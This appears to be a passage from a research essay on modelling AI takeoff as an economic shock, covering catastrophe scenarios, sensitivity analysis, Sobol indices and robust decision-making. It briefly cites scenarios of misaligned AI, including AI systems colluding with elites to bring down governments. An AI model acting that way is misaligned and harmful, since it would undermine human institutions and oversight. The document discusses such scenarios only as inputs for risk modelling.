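Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes that accelerations don't change policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get their more optimistic results by assuming that a planner sets safety spending optimally, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn those results. Competition between AI companies could produce such a failure. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race to build general AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Policy could also fail because nobody can correct it in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth raises the risk, the AI may never take the necessary precautions.

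I would give these failures more weight in a takeoff lasting months than in one lasting decades, because the safety spending that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on takes time to approve, hire for and put to use, and the danger grows in the meantime.

### Ending one danger and starting another

A breakthrough can also change which dangers society faces. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is still desirable if it helps people engineer deadly viruses. In his model, a "time of perils" begins with a sudden jump in the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe. He suggests advanced AI might end this period by providing technologies or strategies that eliminate the threat.

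The start and end of the dangerous period can move separately, since most biology happens in universities and most AI development in companies. Suppose advances in biology start the danger in 2040 and AI ends it in 2060. Faster biology that moves the start to 2035 adds five dangerous years, while an AI breakthrough in 2050 removes ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if acceleration brings the end of the danger forward at least as much as the start.

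Clancy takes his risk estimates from a forecasting tournament in which 170 people, half subject experts and half superforecasters, debated existential risks. The table gives their median probabilities that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, and the yearly hazards these imply.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard, 2030–2050 | Yearly hazard, 2050–2100 |
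|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

The experts' numbers are consistent with a time of perils that is mostly over by mid-century, and after 2050 the two groups almost agree. The conversion is rough because it treats medians for different dates as if they came from one person. At the experts' earlier rate, the chance of such a pandemic is 3.4 per cent over ten perilous years, 6.8 per cent over 20 and 8.4 per cent over 25.

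Clancy calculates that if there is no danger to civilisation as a whole, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new threats raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points. He considers the tournament's forecasts well below that. The question is harder to settle when extinction is possible, because the experts' estimate of the yearly risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, faster science is not worthwhile under the experts' estimate if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

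He deliberately leaves out the danger from misaligned AI, so a modeller who uses AI to end the time of perils has to add the risk from AI in the period that follows. Even a small risk could cancel the benefit. If biological risk after 2050 is only 0.05 per cent a year, an AI that eliminates it in 2050 but introduces an equally severe risk of 0.1 per cent a year doubles the danger.

### Two disasters at once

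In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad combine runaway AI with other disasters. In one story, an engineered organism escapes from a laboratory in 2037, AI makes its spread exponential, and a second leak in 2067 completes the ecological disaster. In another, drought destroys half the world's food production in 2050, and AI systems colluding with elites later bring down most major governments and global trade.

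In Undheim and Ahmad's model, a single disaster mostly just slows growth, but for combinations of disasters they used negative growth rates and allowed little recovery before 2075. They also wrote a "monster" scenario that includes the calamities from all five of their stories, and multiplied its damage by a further 1.1 to 1.3.

Changing the sign of the growth rate matters much more than changing the multiplier. If a shock halves an economy's growth from 3.5 to 1.75 per cent a year, output is still 54 per cent higher after 25 years. If the shock instead makes growth minus 1.75 per cent, output falls by 36 per cent over the same period. Multiplying that negative rate by 1.3 increases the fall to 44 per cent.

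The collapse thus largely follows from the assumptions. Undheim and Ahmad report that most combined scenarios offer no plausible path to recovery, but they had ruled out most of the recovery in advance. The number of disasters needed for a collapse also depends on how they combine the damage. When two simultaneous disasters did twice the damage of one, severe effects began only with five to seven disasters. With a modest interaction between disasters, three to five were enough to put humanity on a path towards extinction, though they put that number at two or more in the paper's conclusion.

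The model also does not estimate how often the disasters would coincide. If AI has no influence on biological risk, the tournament's rate for the years after 2050 gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a major engineered pandemic between 2050 and 2075, the period of runaway AI. If AI raised the hazard to the experts' earlier figure of 0.35 per cent a year, the chance would be 8.4 per cent. Some evidence supports such a link. Clancy cites a 2023 paper by Soice and others in which language models acted as tutors for developing bioweapons, although critics objected that it did not compare them with an ordinary search engine. A modeller could raise the biological hazard from the date of the breakthrough and let the random draws determine how often the two disasters overlap.

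## Which assumptions about the shock change the outcome most?

A single equation is enough to show which features of a shock matter. Suppose an economy's output starts at 1 and, without a breakthrough, grows by 2 per cent a year to reach 1.81 after 30 years. A breakthrough arrives in either year 10 or year 20 and begins to affect output the following year.

| Shock | Output in year 30, shock in year 10 | Output in year 30, shock in year 20 | Total output, shock in year 10 | Total output, shock in year 20 |
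|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.81 | 1.81 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| 50 per cent level shock | 2.72 | 2.72 | 56.5 | 49.7 |
| 20 per cent growth for five years | 4.08 | 4.08 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| 5 per cent growth, permanent | 3.23 | 2.42 | 53.5 | 44.4 |
| 20 per cent growth, permanent | 46.7 | 9.2 | 284 | 71.1 |

The level shock and the five-year pulse give the same final output at either date. Growth multiplies, so 25 years at 2 per cent and five years at 20 per cent give 4.08 in any order. (The pulse has to finish in time, though. If it began in year 27, only three fast years would fit, and output would end at 2.95.)

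With permanent growth of 20 per cent, a ten-year delay cuts final output from 46.7 to 9.2. The delay lowers output only because it removes ten years of fast growth, since a ten-year pulse also gives 9.2 whenever it starts. The start date therefore affects final output only when the change is permanent, which here means that it lasts until the simulation stops.

At a given growth rate, whether the shock is permanent matters far more than when it starts. But a modest permanent change can have a smaller effect than a large temporary one. Permanent growth of 5 per cent takes 14 years to catch up with the 50 per cent jump and 28 years to catch up with the five-year pulse. If it starts in year 10, it overtakes the jump but not the pulse by the end of the run. The shocks would rank differently if the example ran for 50 years.

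Total output over the 30 years depends on when the shock starts in every case. Delaying the start from year 10 to year 20 removes 45 per cent of the extra output from the level shock, 52 per cent from the pulse, 75 per cent from permanent 5 per cent growth and 88 per cent from permanent 20 per cent growth. Permanent 5 per cent growth from year 10 ends with higher annual output than the level shock but produces less in total, because most of its gain comes late.

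If the breakthrough also creates a lasting hazard, its date affects the end point, even for the level shock. Suppose the breakthrough brings a 2 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe. Society then has a 67 per cent chance of reaching year 30 without one if the breakthrough comes in year 10, and an 82 per cent chance if it comes in year 20.

### Why one input at a time can mislead

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others at their usual values. Blanco and colleagues tested their collapse model this way. The method is cheap, and any change in the result must come from the input that moved. It can also miss the most important thing about a model, as two inputs from the example show. Final output with 20 per cent growth is:

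| | Starts in year 20 | Starts in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts five years | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| Lasts until year 30 | 9.2 | 46.7 |

Suppose the modeller's usual settings have growth starting in year 20 and lasting five years. Changing only the date has no effect, and extending only the growth adds 5.1, so the modeller concludes that the date is irrelevant and fixes it. But changing both inputs adds 42.7, more than eight times the sum of the separate effects. A modeller who began with both inputs at their changed values would find that moving the date back to year 20 lowers the result by 37.6.

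In an interaction like this, the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Interactions are built into the self-improvement loops of Cunningham and colleagues, where raising one elasticity has little effect if another in the same loop is close to zero.

Varying one input at a time misses more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, treat the combinations as points in a cube with one dimension for each input. Tests that start at the centre and move one input at a time stay inside a sphere that touches the cube's faces, so they never reach the corners. The sphere fills about half the cube with three inputs, but only a quarter of one per cent with ten. A model with six inputs reaches ten when an imposed shock adds a date, size, duration and hazard.

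Testing one input at a time is adequate for linear models, but models of anything that compounds, such as growth, are non-linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of them. Even so, 42 per cent of the sensitivity analyses whose method they could identify changed one input at a time.

### Sharing out the uncertainty

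Variance-based methods, often named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, vary all the inputs together and then divide the variance in the results among the inputs and their interactions. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if its true value were known while the others stayed uncertain. Its total index also includes every interaction involving it.

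If the four cells in the small table above are equally likely, duration alone accounts for 45 per cent of the variance, the date alone for 28 per cent, and their interaction for the remaining 27 per cent. The date, which appeared irrelevant earlier, therefore has a total index of 55 per cent.

These percentages depend on the input ranges and on how the modeller measures the result. If the date could only be year 14 or year 16, duration alone would account for 93 per cent. If the modeller keeps the original dates but measures the logarithm of output, duration's share is 67 per cent, because the logarithm gives less weight to the extreme value of 46.7. A Sobol index therefore measures an input's importance only for a particular result over particular ranges.

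In Tadepalli's calibration in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, interactions between inputs account for nearly two-fifths of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Efficiency progress has a first-order index of 0.45 and research staff growth has one of 0.11. None of the other four inputs exceeds 0.02, and all six sum to only about 0.61. Such interactions are expected because both of the model's conditions must hold and staff growth enters each of them. The elasticity of substitution has an index of 0.02 here, although it largely determines how much of a jump in AI capability reaches the economy.

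Modellers also have a less technical reason to avoid varying all their assumptions together. The economist Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues cite, suspected that the honest range of results is often too wide to be welcome, which tempts people to narrow the input ranges until the output looks respectable. The temptation is stronger in models of AI takeoff than in most, because a small change in one exponent can determine whether growth fizzles out or reaches a singularity. Readers should therefore check the input ranges before trusting a ranking of which assumptions matter most.

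### When the equations are in doubt

All these tests keep the equations fixed. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) distinguishes parametric uncertainty (how accurate the inputs are) from structural uncertainty (how well the equations represent the real world). Varying the inputs of one model can't remove structural uncertainty.

The exponent p in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is output, can greatly change the outcome even if the growth rate at the breakthrough stays the same. In the 30-year example, suppose the breakthrough arrives in year 10, when output is growing at 5 per cent a year, and output follows this equation from then on. By year 30, output is 2.7 times its year-10 level if p is 1, and four times if p is 1.5. If p is 2, output reaches infinity in year 30. Testing every constant growth rate between 5 and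 20 per cent would miss the acceleration that occurs when p is above 1.

Some models exclude whole classes of future. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), gives the example of International Futures, which simulates 162 countries. Its equations assume that markets and prices will keep allocating resources effectively throughout the century. It therefore can't produce a world in which institutions break down, so it can't show whether a policy would prevent one.

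The remedy is to compare models. *Towards a definition of climate science* recommends comparing models of similar complexity built by different people, and comparing models within a family that starts simple and adds one piece at a time. The second method is especially useful for AI because it isolates the effect of each piece. A modeller could run an imposed shock alone, then let richer societies buy more chips, then let AI contribute to research, and record what changes at each step.

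In climate economics, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) extends the idea by combining components from published climate-economy models into 100 different structures. Each structure yields candidate policies, which the study tests across a range of possible futures. It ranks them by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy would have achieved there. The top-ranked policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest.

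A similar exercise for AI would simulate the same breakthrough under many combinations of assumptions about research, adoption, capital and risk. Most of the large economic models leave out AI's contribution to improving AI, so agreement among existing models could come from that shared omission and would be weaker evidence than it seems.

### Does a simulation only return its assumptions?

The results in the first table restate its assumptions. A modeller who enters 20 per cent growth gets 20 per cent growth back, and a critic could say the same of any simulation with an imposed shock. Saltelli and colleagues report the historian Naomi Oreskes's argument that a prediction can test a theory only if its failure could refute the theory. When a complicated model fails, the fault could lie in the data, the equations or the code rather than in the theory. If the model includes an imposed shock,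 the modeller can always blame that too.

This objection is right about treating such simulations as forecasts, since no number of runs makes the breakthrough more likely or shows how big it would be. But people don't automatically know everything that follows from their assumptions, just as finding the conclusion of a mathematical proof can take considerable work even though the premises contain it.

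Thresholds are worth finding because they can be hard to guess. Growth of 5 per cent needs 28 years to match a five-year boom, and the collapse model has a level of resource use below which depletion never causes a collapse. Orderings can also be informative. In the example, an earlier shock never gives a lower total, and permanent growth never ends below a pulse of the same rate and starting date. Both orderings hold for every positive shock of these forms, so they don't depend on a guess about its size. They may not hold if there are hazards, which a modeller can check by adding one.

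A sceptic can also measure how much a result depends on one assumption by replacing it. If GDP rises after a breakthrough only because the modeller raised GDP growth, the rise will disappear when that assumption is removed. If a policy does well whether the modeller represents the breakthrough as a jump, a pulse or an acceleration, its success doesn't depend on which of these the modeller chose.

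### A policy tested against a technology shock

Lempert and his co-authors designed robust decision-making for what they call deep uncertainty, where analysts don't know the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, or the parties to a decision can't agree on them. In ordinary decision analysis, analysts collect probabilities first and then calculate the best policy. In robust decision-making, they start with a policy, search for futures in which it fails, and then work out how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different policy.

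They applied the method to sustainable development up to 2100, using a simple model that divides the world into North and South. A strategy called No Increase made pollution per unit of output fall as fast as output grew, whatever the cost. In the worst future a computer search found for this strategy, cleaner production in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the strategy wrecked the southern economy. No Increase scored −7 per cent in that future on an index of human development that includes the environment. The best available strategy scored 6 per cent, so the regret was 13 points.

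The researchers then tried Safety Valve, which has the same target but relaxes it if the cost exceeds 1 per cent of GDP. In a sample of 2,278 futures, its regret was above 2 points in only 51. Policymakers should prefer the best alternative only if they consider each of those 51 futures nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of roughly 18 per cent.

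Next, a group of RAND experts tried to think of surprises that would defeat Safety Valve. One was an unforeseen technological advance, a growth-rate shock in the terms used here. The researchers represented it by doubling, from 2030 onwards, the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls without any policy. Another was an epidemic that doubled death rates between 2030 and 2050, which resembles a pulse. When the researchers let the technology shock arrive at any date between 2002 and 2100, the threshold fell from nearly ten times to five, or a combined probability of about 12 per cent. Lempert and colleagues concluded that Safety Valve was still the robust choice, though by a smaller margin.

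I don't read this result as reassurance about AI, and they didn't offer it as policy advice. Their model was too coarse for that, and they expected that their experts, given more time, could have found a surprise that made the strategy fail. Doubling one rate is also mild compared with what fast-takeoff arguments imply. The procedure still carries over, because it shows how much a technology shock weakens the case for a policy without requiring anyone to know when the shock will come.

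Their use of Sobol's method also applies here. They calculated how much each of 41 inputs contributed to a strategy's regret rather than to the model's output. This measure is better for policy because an input can greatly change the output without changing which policy is best. The No Increase strategy was most vulnerable to economic conditions, such as growth and the cost of cleaner production. Safety Valve depended more on the environment and on the values and abilities of future decision-makers.

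The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the inputs. In another sample, of 5,000 futures, No Increase had the smallest maximum regret, so the rule from the climate study would have picked it, even though Safety Valve had lower regret in most futures. Philosophers have also asked which rule is rational. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) assess robust satisficing, which recommends choosing an option that does well enough across many futures, and consider arguments for it from decision theory and voting theory.

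*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) applies robust decision-making to thousands of possible futures to study how automation policy could sustain growth while limiting inequality. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a forum proposal, suggests building shared software for this kind of analysis for organisations that work on AI governance. It acknowledges that organisations using the same base model might make the same mistakes, and that a warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act. In a takeoff lasting months, any policy that waits for such a sign could therefore come too late.

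### What to report

A modeller can describe a shock completely in seven lines. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | The quantity that changes, and what stays the same | Productivity in office work; other work unchanged |
| Date | Fixed or random, and whether people in the model expect it | Random, 3 per cent a year from 2027; unexpected |
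| Size | The old and new values, not just a multiple | Growth rises from 1 to 4 per cent a year |
| Duration | A number of years, or "until the simulation ends" | Ten years |
| Ending | What stops the shock, and what remains afterwards | Tasks that need people become the limit; growth returns to 1 per cent and the gain remains |
| Linked hazards | Every risk that changes with the shock, including any one-time risk | Yearly risk of collapse rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for 20 years; no one-time risk |
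| Tested range | The range of each input, which inputs vary together, and which equations were replaced | Yearly chance 1 to 10 per cent, new growth rate 2 to 10 per cent, duration two years to permanent, added yearly risk 0 to 2 per cent; all varied together, then repeated with the growth equation |

If some inputs are likely to be correlated, as the date and speed of takeoff are in the AI Futures Model, the modeller should sample them jointly and state how they are related.

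Modellers should report a run without the shock, the length of the simulation, and both the final and the total value of whatever the model measures. They should also report the point at which the main conclusion reverses. A finding such as "the policy is worthwhile unless the added risk exceeds 0.8 per cent a year" is more useful than an average over all runs, because a reader who disagrees with the modeller about the risk can still use it.
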